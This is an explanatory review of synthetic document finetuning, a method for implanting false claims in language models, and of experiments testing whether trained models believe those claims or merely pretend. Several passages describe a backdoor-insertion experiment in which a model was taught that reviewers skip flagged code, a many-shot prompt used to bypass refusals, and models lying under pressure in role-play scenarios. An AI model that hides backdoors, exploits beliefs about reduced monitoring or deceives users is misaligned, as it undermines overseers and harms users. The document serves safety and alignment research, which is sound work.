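# Belief versus fictional framing in models trained on synthetic documents

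## Background: implanting a claim by training on synthetic documents

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) is a method for changing what a language model asserts about the world. Researchers choose a claim, usually a false one, use one language model to write thousands of documents that treat it as true, and train another model on them. After this training, a model that used to recommend baking cakes at 350°F can recommend 450°F and give reasons for it.

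Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) presented the method as a general tool for editing what models believe in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) later tested it more extensively in *Believe It or Not*. Both groups worked largely at or with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

In pretraining, developers train a model on a very large body of text to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Most of the information the model can give about ovens or gravity comes from this stage. Finetuning is a much smaller, later round of training on chosen material, for instance to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. A system prompt is text that a developer places ahead of the conversation to steer the answers without changing the model itself. Researchers can use one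 to tell an unaltered model to pretend that cakes bake at 450°F, then compare it with the trained model. A LoRA adapter is a way to finetune with less computation and memory. Training keeps a large weight matrix $W$ fixed and learns a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices, so that the model computes with $W + BA$. The inner dimension that $B$ and $A$ share, called the rank, limits how complicated the correction can be.

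### From a universe context to a trained model

The procedure begins with a universe context, a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the implanted claim is true. For the cake claim, Wang and colleagues' false version of baking includes the number and also has the cook put frozen butter in the batter, whereas the true version calls for butter at room temperature. The extra detail makes the claim easier to accept and answers questions that the claim alone leaves open. For example, another implanted claim is that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The universe context can specify whether this would change the length of the year, so that the documents can be consistent with each other.

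Wang and colleagues next have a language model condense the context into a list of key facts. For each fact, the model lists types of document in which it might appear online, such as textbooks or news articles. It expands each type into specific ideas, such as a chapter on oven settings for apprentice bakers, and then writes several full documents for each idea. Slocum and colleagues also tried training on invented conversations instead of documents. In one example they print, an assistant calls 450°F an established professional standard, says it produces a perfect dark crust and an even rise within 45 minutes, and adds a reading list.

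In the last step of writing, a model critiques and revises every document, removing leftovers such as a "[Name Here]" placeholder and any statement that contradicts the universe context. Wang and colleagues first reported a very large benefit from revision. They corrected this in June 2025, after finding that a bug had kept the universe context from the model that wrote the first drafts, making those drafts worse than they should have been. With the bug fixed, the benefit was more modest.

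Slocum and colleagues rewrote their corpora to test which features of the documents help implant a claim. Consistency with the universe context helped a good deal, and so did restating the claim bluntly. Realism mattered much less, and replacing invented experts with famous real ones made no difference. With the corpus fixed at 40,000 texts, paraphrases of the universe context did about as well as varied documents on direct questions about the claim, but clearly worse on questions that involved only its consequences. A high score on direct questions is therefore weak evidence that the claim has been integrated with the model's other knowledge.

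Slocum and colleagues' standard recipe starts from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta had already finetuned as an assistant. They mix 40,000 synthetic documents with 40,000 pages of ordinary web text, put a short tag in front of each synthetic document, and train a LoRA adapter of rank 64 on the mixture. They include the web text because a model trained only on synthetic documents starts to bring up the claim where it does not belong. In one of their illustrations, a model trained on a false account of the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentions the drug when giving advice about careers in healthcare policy.

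The training signal is the same as in pretraining. For a document with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

which means making each token more probable given the ones before it. Nobody marks any sentence as true or false. After the words "preheat the oven to", the number 450 just becomes likelier. A model could lower this loss by coming to treat 450°F as the right temperature for cakes. It could also lower it by learning what a certain family of documents tends to contain, and the formula counts only the predictions.

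This method is cheap by the standards of the field. One claim takes some 20 million tokens, or roughly 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, which Slocum and colleagues generated with a small Claude model for around $80. Fewer documents can be enough. The model's answers typically began to move towards the claim with between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, although more documents kept helping with the least plausible claims.

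### Four kinds of claim

Some false claims are easier to implant than others. Slocum and colleagues sort their 24 false claims into four kinds by how strongly the model's earlier training contradicts them. Two of the kinds have "cutoff" in their names, which refers to the date the model's pretraining data ends.

| Kind of claim | Example | What stands against it |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic scientific or historical knowledge |
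| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, once someone looks closely |
| Before-cutoff | In 2022 the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour | Reports of the real event in the training data |
| After-cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |

Wang and colleagues, who did not use the subtle category, count the cake claim as egregious. Their egregious claims include both an oven set 100 degrees too hot and the claim that the results of mathematical expressions depend on where on Earth they are calculated, and a model is unlikely to find the two equally implausible. Slocum and colleagues used a finer measure, giving the model multiple-choice questions before any finetuning and recording how much probability it put on the false option. That probability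 predicted fairly well how far SDF would later succeed, with $r^2$ near 0.6 on most of their tests. Asking the model directly to rate a claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 was much less predictive.

The synthetic documents contribute less to high scores on after-cutoff claims than they seem to. For these claims, the researchers chose surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and the false version often says that the event did not happen. A model that hasn't been trained on the documents already tends to rate the false version as more likely.

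### Four ways of asking

Wang and colleagues test whether training has implanted a claim by writing a true universe context to go with the false one and generating four types of question from the pair.

- *MCQ Knowledge* is a factual multiple-choice question with four options, and the model scores when it picks the option that fits the implanted claim. The true answer may not be among the options at all.
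- *MCQ Distinguish* is a multiple-choice question that puts the true and the false version side by side, for example 350°F and 450°F.
- *Open-Ended Belief* is an open question about the topic, such as how to bake a good cake. A second language model acts as judge and decides whether the answer fits the false version or the true one better.
- *Generative Distinguish* gives the model both universe contexts in full and asks it to reason about which is more likely to be true. Slocum and colleagues use a test of the same form under the name Context Comparison.

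The four tests differ in whether the question raises the possibility that the claim is false and whether the model may reason before it answers. Generative Distinguish raises that possibility and allows reasoning, and Wang and colleagues regard it as their most stringent test. They also think it comes closest to real use, where a model working through a long task may find evidence for the truth and have time to think about it.

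On MCQ Knowledge, an untrained model already scores above the 25 per cent expected from blind guessing, because the wording of a question can give away the answer. On open questions about recent events, models often decline to answer on the ground that the event falls after their cutoff, about 50 per cent of the time before SDF and about 20 per cent after it. Wang and colleagues and Slocum and colleagues both exclude these refusals from the score, and Slocum and colleagues also discard any open answer that the judge rates as ambiguous. The belief rate from such a test is therefore the share of clear answers that fit the implanted claim.

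### Why anyone would implant a falsehood

Much of the demand for SDF comes from safety research. To test whether their methods can detect a dangerous model, researchers deliberately build one with a known flaw, called a model organism. Slocum and colleagues point to an earlier auditing exercise in which SDF and reinforcement learning gave a model a hidden quirk that separate teams then had to find. Researchers can also implant a false claim to make a model's misbehavior easier to detect. Wang and colleagues trained a model on documents saying that human reviewers always skip code that follows a comment such as "ignore the below code", then instructed it to insert backdoors (hidden security holes) into its programs. The model sometimes wrote such a comment, which would let an overseer find the backdoor by searching for the comment.

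Another use is to keep a model from revealing dangerous knowledge by teaching it wrong answers. Wang and colleagues taught a model false instructions for making ricin and methamphetamine, among other things, and then used a prompt with 400 examples of compliance to get past its refusals. The model almost always gave the false instructions.

Pretence would undermine most of this. A model is pretending, in this sense, if it answers as if a claim were true while still treating it as false for other purposes. If the model still holds the real recipe for ricin and gives the false one only because the question resembles its training documents, a differently worded question may bring out the real one. If a test model only plays along with the story that nobody reviews its code, the researcher who wanted to learn how it acts when it thinks it is unwatched learns only how it acts in a story.

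Some uses, however, do not require the model to fully believe the claim. In the backdoor experiment, the model almost never judged the claim about code reviewers true on Generative Distinguish, but it still acted on it. Wang and colleagues note that stating the claim in the system prompt also worked, so the experiment did not need SDF. They expect the difference between SDF and prompting to matter in more realistic settings, where a model might disregard a system prompt it disbelieves. They also suggest that making a hostile model uncertain about how closely its operators monitor it would be enough to mislead it.

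The method has since become a routine tool. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how staff there regularly use the method and how they have adjusted it. Researchers now also use it for purposes other than implanting falsehoods. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) train models on synthetic documents about the models' own specification, the developer's text setting out how a model should behave. They report that this changes which values the models take from later training.

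### Belief, or a world the model can enter

Slocum and colleagues found that SDF often implants a claim so that the model uses it in related tasks, defends it when challenged and represents it internally much as it represents genuine knowledge. Claims that contradict basic knowledge of the world did not hold up under scrutiny, and their internal representations remained distinguishable from those of true statements.

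Wang and colleagues define belief loosely, as behaving consistently with a claim across a wide range of contexts, and leave open whether language models have beliefs in any deeper sense. Some of their results are hard to classify even under this definition. After they trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about inverse-cube gravity, it used the cube law to solve a physics problem. But when they showed it both accounts of gravity and asked which was more likely, it identified the cube law as false.

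The training may have produced a real but weak belief, which the model abandoned once it saw the alternative. Or the model may have learned the world of the documents as a reader learns the world of a novel, and used it only when a prompt seemed to be set there. Both accounts fit the two answers about gravity. The question is which account fits a given model and claim, and what further test would distinguish them.

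## What belief, pretence and a cued world each predict

A model that recommends baking cakes at 450°F may believe the claim or be pretending to, but it may also have taken something in the prompt as a request for that answer. A model that goes back to 350°F halfway through a task may have failed to recall a claim that it would affirm if asked. There are five accounts to distinguish, and the cake claim can serve as the example for all of them.

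- *Belief.* The model treats 450°F as it treats what it learned in ordinary pretraining, such as the boiling point of water. It does so across questions, actions and frames, a frame being the setting of a question, such as a request for criticism or a story.
- *Pretence.* The model answers 450°F but still holds it to be false, and goes back to 350°F when the pretending stops.
- *A cued world.* The model has learned a body of claims about baking that it uses only when something in the prompt signals that they apply, for instance a tone like that of the training documents. Otherwise it uses 350°F.
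- *Following an apparent instruction.* The model reads the prompt as asking for a 450°F answer and complies. Someone who withdraws the request should get 350°F.
- *Learned but not recalled.* The model affirms 450°F when the subject comes up. In a task that involves an oven only in passing, the claim does not come to mind and the model falls back on older habits.

Pretence is easy to confuse with a cued world, but a model that is pretending has access to the truth throughout. A model with a cued world has two sets of baking facts, and the prompt selects one, so the model need not treat 450°F as false while giving it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes both possibilities for a model trained to give a wrong answer after a trigger. The model may treat the answer as false, or it may have learned that the trigger changes which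 answer is right.

### What distinguishes belief from its neighbours

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind take their test for belief from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Taking what Dennett called the intentional stance means treating a system as a rational agent with certain beliefs and desires, and predicting its behavior from them. The system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief gives good predictions, whether or not anyone can find the belief written down inside it. Someone who knows two of the three (beliefs, desires and actions) can often infer the third. A dog that heads for an unattended plate presumably wants food, so it presumably believes there is food on the plate. With a language model, the desires are as uncertain as the beliefs. A model that writes 450°F into a cake recipe may believe that cakes need that temperature, or it may be trying to give the user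 what the prompt seems to call for.

People also act on things they only assume or imagine, so good predictions alone do not single out belief. In *Doxastic Deliberation*, Shah and Velleman (2005) use "accepting" to mean regarding a claim as true, which believing, assuming and imagining all involve. They argue that belief is the kind of acceptance that is regulated for truth and is correct if and only if the claim is true. A person can decide to imagine that cakes bake at 450°F whatever the facts are, but apparently cannot decide to believe it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* also draws this contrast.

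The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen used "acceptance" more narrowly, to mean a policy of taking a claim as a premise in some context. He took belief to be a disposition to feel that a claim is true. A defence lawyer can therefore accept that her client is innocent for the length of the trial without believing it. A model that follows an apparent instruction would be doing something close to this.

A model may hold on to an implanted claim because it believes the claim or because it is staying in a role. Slocum and colleagues count it as a sign of deep belief when a model maintains the claim through four turns of argument with a second model. But a belief ought to give way to good evidence, whereas a child using a banana as a telephone already knows it is a banana, so being told this gives her no reason to stop. A better test compares the implanted claim with something the model genuinely knows.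 If the model believes the cake claim, it should give it up about as readily as it would give up an equally familiar fact about baking bread.

### How pretence can pass for belief

In *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense*, Nichols and Stich explain how a person can reason from a claim without coming to believe it. They propose that the mind has a workspace, the Possible World Box, separate from its stores of beliefs and desires. Pretence starts when a premise such as "this banana is a telephone" goes into the box. The pretender's ordinary beliefs go in too, but the mechanism that revises beliefs in everyday life alters or removes any that conflict with the premise. Ordinary inference then works on whatever is in the box.

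In an experiment by the psychologist Alan Leslie, two-year-olds pretended to fill two cups, and the experimenter turned one upside down and shook it. When he asked them to point to the empty cup, they chose that one, although both cups had been empty throughout. Nichols and Stich had college students act out a visit to a fast-food restaurant. One student, playing the cashier, charged $4.85 for an imaginary meal, took $20 in play money and correctly gave $15.15 in change.

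Pretence does not normally turn into belief, because the mind keeps what is pretended separate from what is believed, a separation Nichols and Stich call cognitive quarantine. A child who pretends to phone her father on a banana remembers the game but does not later think that she spoke to him. People can still act on a pretence, and on this theory they do so from a real desire to behave in a way that fits the imagined situation.

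Nichols and Stich were writing about people, and a language model may have no such workspace. Some philosophers doubt that people have one either, and think ordinary beliefs and desires are enough to explain pretending. But if pretenders and believers use the same inferences, then skilful reasoning from an implanted claim cannot show whether a model believes the claim or is pretending. Slocum and colleagues ask their trained models about safety rules in bakery kitchens or the cost of maintaining a bakery's equipment, both of which hotter ovens would affect. A model that works out these consequences may be doing what the student cashier did. It would be more telling to test the quarantine by checking whether the claim turns up where nothing has started a pretence, and whether the model can still use its old belief.

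Actions that risk a loss look like a promising source of such evidence, but philosophers disagree about how much actions can reveal. Velleman argued that imagining something can motivate a person just as believing it does, so motivation alone cannot distinguish the two. O'Brien, in *Imagination and the motivational view of belief*, answers that "behaving as if a claim were true" is too loose a description to pick out a single motivational role. Van Leeuwen, in *The Motivational Role of Belief*, also rejects Velleman's argument, because beliefs determine whether and when a person acts on what they imagine. For example, an actor playing a king stops when he comes to believe that the theatre is on fire. Ichino agrees with Velleman about motivation but distinguishes the two attitudes by what gives rise to them and by the inferences that connect them to other thoughts. Glüer and Wikforss prefer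 to define belief by its full functional role, including its part in theoretical reasoning, which would mean that no single kind of behavior can establish whether someone believes a claim. Van Leeuwen's point applies most directly to the cake claim. The prospect of a ruined batch would expose a pretence only if the model treated the batch as real.

### Whether a language model can pretend

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, deny that a chatbot literally has beliefs. In their account, the model produces text that suits a character, usually a helpful assistant, and it is "role-play all the way down", with no authentic voice behind the character. If they are right, nothing behind the character believes the figure is 350°F while the character says 450°F, and the contrast between belief and pretence loses its ordinary meaning.

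The model need not even commit to one character. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a person who plays twenty questions with a chatbot, gives up, and asks it to reveal the object. If the chatbot generates that reply again, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers, because it had never settled on one. Similarly, a model trained on the cake documents might have no settled view of whether 450°F is fact or fiction until it is asked what is really true, in which case its answer would not reveal a belief it already held.

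This is a serious objection to talk of what a model "really" thinks, but the practical question remains, because Shanahan and colleagues recover most of the distinction by applying it to the characters a model plays. They describe a chatbot whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup and which names France as the champions. It is playing an honest character with outdated information in its weights, so it says something false in good faith. Another chatbot might play a swindler. Good-faith errors stay much the same when the model answers again, while a swindler's story has to change with what each listener already knows. Similarly, SDF might have changed the information that an honest assistant draws on, or it might have taught the model to play someone from the documents. Researchers can test for either outcome without deciding whether a model literally believes anything.

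Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models, which have had no training after pretraining, and they say it is unclear how well their picture fits finetuned ones. Most work on SDF starts from finetuned assistants. In the later *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, Shanahan (2024) grants that role play differs little from authenticity in some narrow contexts. He suggests that a longer lifetime and a persistent memory could narrow the gap for needs, desires and selfhood too.

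Smith and colleagues' persona experiments make the distinction look fairly sharp in some cases. They took one set of scenarios from MASK, a benchmark that measures whether models lie under pressure. In one, a Secret Service agent is guarding a facility underneath the White House after an incident that nobody else knows about, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, and added descriptions of its own posture and expression, as in a short story. When the researchers told Gemini after MASK scenarios that it could stop role-playing and asked it about itself, it almost always returned to its real identity.

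A system prompt saying "You are Qwen", the name of a rival model, had a more lasting effect. Gemini stopped claiming to be Qwen only after long questioning with convincing evidence, or under contrived prompts like those used in jailbreaks. When the prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen", Gemini dropped the claim once it was told it could stop role-playing. Smith and colleagues conclude that the "You are Qwen" prompt had changed what Gemini believed about itself. They reject the explanation that Gemini was just obeying its system prompt, because the "pretend" version did not have the same effect.

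That argument is weaker than it looks, because "Pretend" announces a game that a user can call off, while "You are Qwen" doesn't. One version of the plain prompt also instructed the model on what to say if a user asked about its background. The experiment does show that models given permission to stop drop some personas and keep others, but a model could keep a persona because its beliefs have changed or because it is following instructions.

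Obedience better explains another of their cases. Smith and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model, a multiple-choice question about viruses. The prompt said that a correct answer would help the user make a biological weapon, and it demanded a single-letter answer. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to explain this. Gemma seems to have been looking for a way to refuse while still supplying a letter, although Smith and colleagues allow that it may have wanted to deceive the user but been unable to keep quiet about it.

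Smith and colleagues had hoped that SDF would avoid such ambiguities by letting researchers train a known false belief into a model and then take it as given. They no longer think it does, because checking whether the training worked requires the same methods as checking whether a model holds any belief, and role play and changes of context can affect an implanted claim as much as any other. They think that whether a claim stays stable across contexts probably depends more on its content than on how the model acquired it.

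### Looking for belief inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, expect to learn more from a model's internals than from its behavior. Researchers usually measure how strongly a person believes something by offering a bet. A model cannot collect its winnings and may not care about money, but researchers can read and alter everything that goes on inside it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for a mechanism that tags sentences as true or false, and whose tags the model uses in deciding what to write. They set out four requirements, which a candidate mechanism can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

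*Accuracy* means that the tags are mostly right where the model should know the answer. *Coherence* means that the tags stay the same when a statement is rephrased and are logically consistent, so that a model that tags "cakes bake at 450°F" as true tags its negation as false. *Uniformity* means that the same method of reading the tags works for ovens, cities and numbers. *Use* means that the model relies on the tags. If researchers alter the activations so that "umbrellas keep people dry" is tagged as false, the model should start giving worse advice about rain.

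An implanted claim is false by design, so researchers cannot apply the accuracy standard to the claim itself. They would have to find a tag that works on settled facts and then apply it to the 450°F claim. Herrmann and Levinstein considered asking instead whether a belief is reasonable given the model's evidence. They rejected this standard for most models as too hard to test, but thought it might suit models trained on synthetic text. Even for those models, it does not clearly settle whether believing the cake claim is reasonable, because the model was trained on a great many recipes that say 350°F and then on thousands of documents supporting 450°F.

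Herrmann and Levinstein point out that properties other than truth can satisfy coherence, such as being true at some particular world. This weakness matters particularly for SDF, because researchers revise the cake documents until they describe a consistent world. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, could track whether a statement is true in those documents and give perfectly coherent results even for a model that treats them as fiction.

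### Predictions for the cake claim

The predictions in the table are this report's own synthesis and do not appear in the works discussed above. "The cue" means anything in a prompt that resembles the training documents, such as talk of professional baking standards. In the costly action, the model controls an oven, and a wrong setting would ruin a large order.

| Account | Plain question | "What is really true?" | Request for criticism | Costly action | Prompt without the cue | Internal signs of falsehood |
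|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 450°F | 450°F | Defends 450°F, short of good evidence against it | 450°F | 450°F | No more than for genuine knowledge |
| Pretence | 450°F | 350°F, if the question ends the pretence | Calls 450°F an error, if criticism falls outside the pretence | 350°F, if the model treats the stakes as real | 350°F, if the cue is what starts the pretence | Present even while the model says 450°F |
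| Cued world | 450°F, if the question carries the cue | 450°F with the cue, 350°F without it | Defends 450°F with the cue, rejects it without | 450°F with the cue, 350°F without it | 350°F | Present only without the cue |
| Apparent instruction | 450°F, if the wording seems to invite it | 350°F, because the request has changed | Calls 450°F an error, because the user wants errors | Whichever setting the task seems to ask for | 350°F, if the cue was what looked like an instruction | Present |
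| Learned but not recalled | 450°F | 450°F | Defends 450°F once the text raises the subject | 350°F, unless the task brings the claim to mind | 450°F if asked directly, often 350°F otherwise | None when the prompt states the claim |

A plain question can't distinguish belief, pretence and a cued world, because all three allow the answer 450°F. Asking what is really true doesn't reliably distinguish them either. Slocum and colleagues use a version that tells the model it was finetuned on something false and should "answer according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". An obedient model may change its answer because the prompt appears to ask for a change, and a model that believes the claim may defer to a user who evidently knows about the training. A steady answer of 450°F doesn't prove belief, because a model playing a role can stay in it when asked. Asking for criticism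 has a similar flaw, because it implies that the text contains a mistake, and 450°F is an obvious candidate for any model that remembers ordinary recipes.

If the model chooses 350°F when its action has real consequences, that would count against belief but fit all four of the other accounts. The opposite result would not prove belief, because a role-player with access to tools can act in character. Shanahan and colleagues remark that someone tricked into sending real money would hardly be comforted to learn that the chatbot was only playing a part.

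Leaving out the cue helps only if researchers know what the cue is. If they remove the professional language but the model was responding to the word "cake", a cued world will look like belief. If every question about cake temperatures counts as a cue, the two accounts predict the same behavior, so behavioral tests can't distinguish them. Internal signs can mislead if a probe tracks common opinion instead of the model's beliefs. A model that believed cakes should be baked at 450°F would still have learned that most people say 350°F, and such a probe would wrongly classify the 450°F claim as one the model treats as false.

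Results from several columns can rule out some accounts, and a follow-up can often separate those that remain. Suppose the model answers 450°F to a plain question but sets the oven to 350°F in a task. The researcher can repeat the task with a neutral reminder that cakes need a particular temperature, without naming one or imitating the documents. The reminder should move the setting to 450°F if the model had merely failed to recall the claim, but not if it was only pretending when it answered the question.

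## Comparing the trained model with one told to pretend

An instructed pretender is the original model prompted to answer as if the implanted claim were true. Its weights are unchanged, so if it recommends baking a cake at 450°F, the recommendation comes from the instruction and not from a new belief about cakes. Researchers can therefore use it as a control by asking it the same questions they ask the trained model. If the pretender also passes a test, passing that test is not enough to show that the trained model believes the claim.

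A little probability makes this more exact. Suppose that a trained model either believes the claim ($B$) or is pretending ($R$), and that it gives an answer that fits the claim. Then

$$\frac{P(B \mid \text{fits})}{P(R \mid \text{fits})} = \frac{P(\text{fits} \mid B)}{P(\text{fits} \mid R)} \times \frac{P(B)}{P(R)}.$$

The pretender's score is an estimate of $P(\text{fits} \mid R)$. If a believer would give a fitting answer 95 per cent of the time and a pretender 20 per cent, one fitting answer from the trained model multiplies the odds of belief by almost five. If the pretender always gives a fitting answer, no number of fitting answers from the trained model can raise the odds of belief.

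Wang and colleagues tested an original model with the claim stated in its system prompt, treating this as a simpler method that SDF should outperform. In *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?*, James Lucassen, who works on AI safety, instead uses the prompted model to check the tests themselves. He argues that stating a falsehood in a prompt does not make a model believe it in the sense that matters, so a high score from the prompted model is a false positive. In Wang and colleagues' results, the prompted model did fairly well on the two multiple-choice tests and worse on Open-Ended Belief and Generative Distinguish. The latter two therefore looked like better measures of belief until Lucassen tried stronger prompts.

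### The honey experiment

Lucassen implanted the false claim that honey spoils quickly because of its high sugar content. In fact, the sugar helps preserve honey by drawing water out of bacteria. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote 10,000 documents that mentioned the claim, and Lucassen finetuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on them for three epochs (full passes through the set). Claude also wrote 50 questions for each of Wang and colleagues' four tests.

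The original model scored about 0 per cent on almost every test, so lucky guesses and hints in the wording contributed little. After training, the model scored about 60 per cent on MCQ Knowledge, 48 on MCQ Distinguish, 78 on Open-Ended Belief and 52 on Generative Distinguish. Lucassen roughly estimates that Wang and colleagues would have got similar scores for an egregious claim with the same amount of training.

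He then tried to match these scores by prompting the original model. Stating the honey claim in the system prompt worked poorly on everything except MCQ Knowledge. Next he added worked examples, each consisting of a system prompt containing a different falsehood, a question, and an answer consistent with that falsehood. The falsehoods were common misconceptions, such as that the Great Wall of China is visible from space or that glass is a slow-flowing liquid. One example made the scores slightly worse. Ten examples clearly improved Open-Ended Belief but had little effect on MCQ Distinguish.

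Lucassen suspected that the misconceptions made the purpose of the examples unclear, so he replaced them with ten absurd falsehoods, including that Alexis de Tocqueville was the first President of the United States and that the Pacific Ocean is smaller than Lake Superior. With these in its prompt, the original model beat the trained honey model on all four tests. Compared with the models Wang and colleagues had trained, it did better on MCQ Knowledge and Generative Distinguish, equally well on Open-Ended Belief, and worse on MCQ Distinguish.

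Finally, he told the model to pretend that the "false fact" about honey was true and to answer all questions accordingly. It scored 100 per cent on all four tests. He then added either a warning that the model had just been finetuned on something false or a statement of the true fact, two prompts that Wang and colleagues had used as checks. With either one, the model still scored at or near 100 per cent.

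The perfect score on Generative Distinguish matters most because Wang and colleagues had considered that test their most stringent. But a model following an instruction to pretend can also pretend to weigh the two accounts against each other.

The trained honey model did worse on every test than the model told to pretend. Its lapses suggest that training did not produce as thorough a pretence as the prompt did. They don't rule out intermittent pretence, and a weak belief or a world the model adopts when cued could also produce scores between 48 and 78 per cent.

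### When a statement works as an instruction

Lucassen thinks the absurd examples helped because they worked as an instruction to pretend. An assistant that says glass flows might just be wrong, but one that says the Pacific is smaller than Lake Superior is more likely to be playing along, and the model can infer that it should do the same. He concludes that language models sometimes treat a plain statement of something implausible as a request to act it out, as they do with prompts like "you are an expert chess player". He thinks this could distort safety experiments in which researchers tell a model that it will now be shut down, or that its developer is going to train it to hate animals.

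The evidence supports little more than "sometimes". The honey claim was itself a flat, implausible statement, and on its own it did poorly on three of the four tests. The model reliably pretended the claim was true only after ten demonstrations or an explicit instruction. Lucassen got similar results with a second claim, that bleach is an effective sports drink, but he reports the whole sequence for only one model.

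It still raises a difficulty for SDF. Thousands of documents affirming the same implausible claim might teach the model that it is supposed to go along with the claim, as the ten absurd examples did. The parallel is loose, because the documents contain no assistant answering questions for the model to imitate. But if training did have this effect, high scores on the four tests would not reveal it.

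### Whether it is enough to ask straight

Lucassen considers the objection that the instructed pretender might show only that people can spoil a good test by interfering with it. Models generally answer from their actual beliefs when asked directly, and the four tests were designed to be direct. Similarly, a pregnancy test is still a good test even though someone could get a false positive by adding synthetic hormones to the sample.

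He accepts the objection when the aim is to measure what an ordinary model believes. He thinks it fails when researchers use the tests to develop methods of implanting beliefs, because they try many recipes and keep whichever scores highest. If one recipe works by getting the model to pretend, a test on which a pretending model scores 100 per cent will favor that recipe, even though nobody intended it. Removing any hint of pretence from the questions doesn't prevent this, because the training may already have taught the model to pretend.

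Slocum and colleagues tried several variants of each method they studied and reported the best. They developed their recipe for synthetic document finetuning (SDF) on a Llama 70B model, which then showed the highest belief rates of the models they tested. They do not know whether this is because claims are unusually easy to implant in that model or because they had fitted the recipe to it.

In their work on prompting, they had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 system prompts, each meant to be as convincing as possible, and kept the one that scored highest on Context Comparison, their version of Generative Distinguish. With the selected prompts, the model used the claims widely but often abandoned them under pressure.

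### What prompted models keep and what they give up

Slocum and colleagues' prompts were meant to persuade the model, whereas Lucassen's final prompt openly called the claim false. Neither kind of prompt changes the weights, so both show how much a model can do without lasting learning. Slocum and colleagues also tried two alternatives, which worked less well than persuasion. One gave the model 20 sample exchanges, eight affirming the implanted claim and 12 giving true answers about unrelated subjects. The other, which worked worst, put the whole false universe context in the system prompt.

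The table sets prompted models beside trained ones. The percentages are Lucassen's, for the honey claim, and the other results are Slocum and colleagues'.

| Test | Original model with a prompt | Model trained with SDF | Can a pass separate belief from pretence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice tests and Open-Ended Belief | 100% when told to pretend | 48% to 78% | No |
| Generative Distinguish or Context Comparison | 100% when told to pretend; low on egregious claims when persuaded | 52%; low on egregious claims | No, though a failure counts against belief |
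| Open questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean | Same as in English | Same as in English | No |
| Practical tasks, consequences and rough estimates | Uses the claim widely, less so in tasks if it is egregious | Much the same | No |
| Instruction to scrutinize its beliefs | Falls substantially | Falls slightly | To some extent |
| Request to criticize a text that supports the claim | Falls substantially | Holds, except for the least plausible claims | To some extent |
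| Four turns of debate with a second model | Often abandons the claim | Mostly holds, less so for egregious claims | To some extent |

Prompted models do as well as trained ones at using the claim indirectly, as one would expect from Nichols and Stich's account of pretence. One of the claims Slocum and colleagues used is that financial traders unconsciously place their orders at prices related by Fibonacci ratios, a discovery credited in the universe context to an invented Dr. Elena Marconi. When a user asked, without mentioning Fibonacci, whether a master's degree in finance should require courses in psychology and neuroscience, the trained and prompted models both recommended the courses and cited Marconi's research.

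Another pair of transcripts suggests that a finer measure might show a difference. The user asked for an estimate of the yearly tuition revenue from graduate programs combining psychology and quantitative finance in the northeastern United States. Both models mentioned the Fibonacci effect, but the trained model estimated about $66 million and the prompted model $23 million. A third model, which Slocum and colleagues had edited with a different method, did not use the claim and also estimated about $23 million. The prompted model may therefore have mentioned the effect without including it in the calculation. Chance could easily explain three numbers, but researchers could compare many such estimates instead of only asking a judge whether the reasoning fits the claim.

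The two kinds of model differ more clearly when challenged. In August 2022 Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed protections for abortion rights from the state constitution. Slocum and colleagues implanted the claim that it had passed by 52 to 48 per cent. When told in a prompt that it had been finetuned on something false and should answer from what it actually believed, the trained model still reported that the amendment had passed and gave the invented margin. The prompted model replied that voters had defeated the amendment and corrected the earlier statement.

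Slocum and colleagues also tested a model told to pretend, using Lucassen's wording but replacing his single sentence with the full universe context. The model scored well on Open-Ended Belief and MCQ Distinguish, but did poorly once they told it to scrutinize its own reasoning. They take this as evidence that SDF models are not simply pretending. However, Lucassen's pretending model still scored at or near 100 per cent after a warning about false finetuning.

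The wording may explain the difference. The pretence prompt already includes the information that the claim is false, so a warning that something is false adds nothing new. An instruction to answer from what the model actually believes is, in effect, an instruction to stop pretending. A scrutiny test can therefore distinguish belief from pretence only if its wording makes a model known to be pretending stop, and researchers can check this before using the test on a trained model.

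Another result suggests that training and prompting work differently. When Slocum and colleagues gave their persuasive prompts to models they had already trained, belief rates rose marginally for subtle and before-cutoff claims and fell significantly for egregious ones. If both methods worked by getting the model to pretend, adding the prompt should not have made it less willing to do so. The prompt may instead have drawn the model's attention to a claim it was inclined to doubt.

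None of this rules out the possibility that the model learned to pretend during training. A prompted model makes the claim because of an instruction, which a later instruction can cancel. A trained model has no such instruction in its prompt. If it had learned to play along with a claim, it might not connect a request for its real opinion with that habit, and its consistent answers would look like belief. System prompts are also a fairly weak comparison. Slocum and colleagues found that a universe context changed a model's answers more when it appeared as a simulated web search result than when it was in the system prompt.

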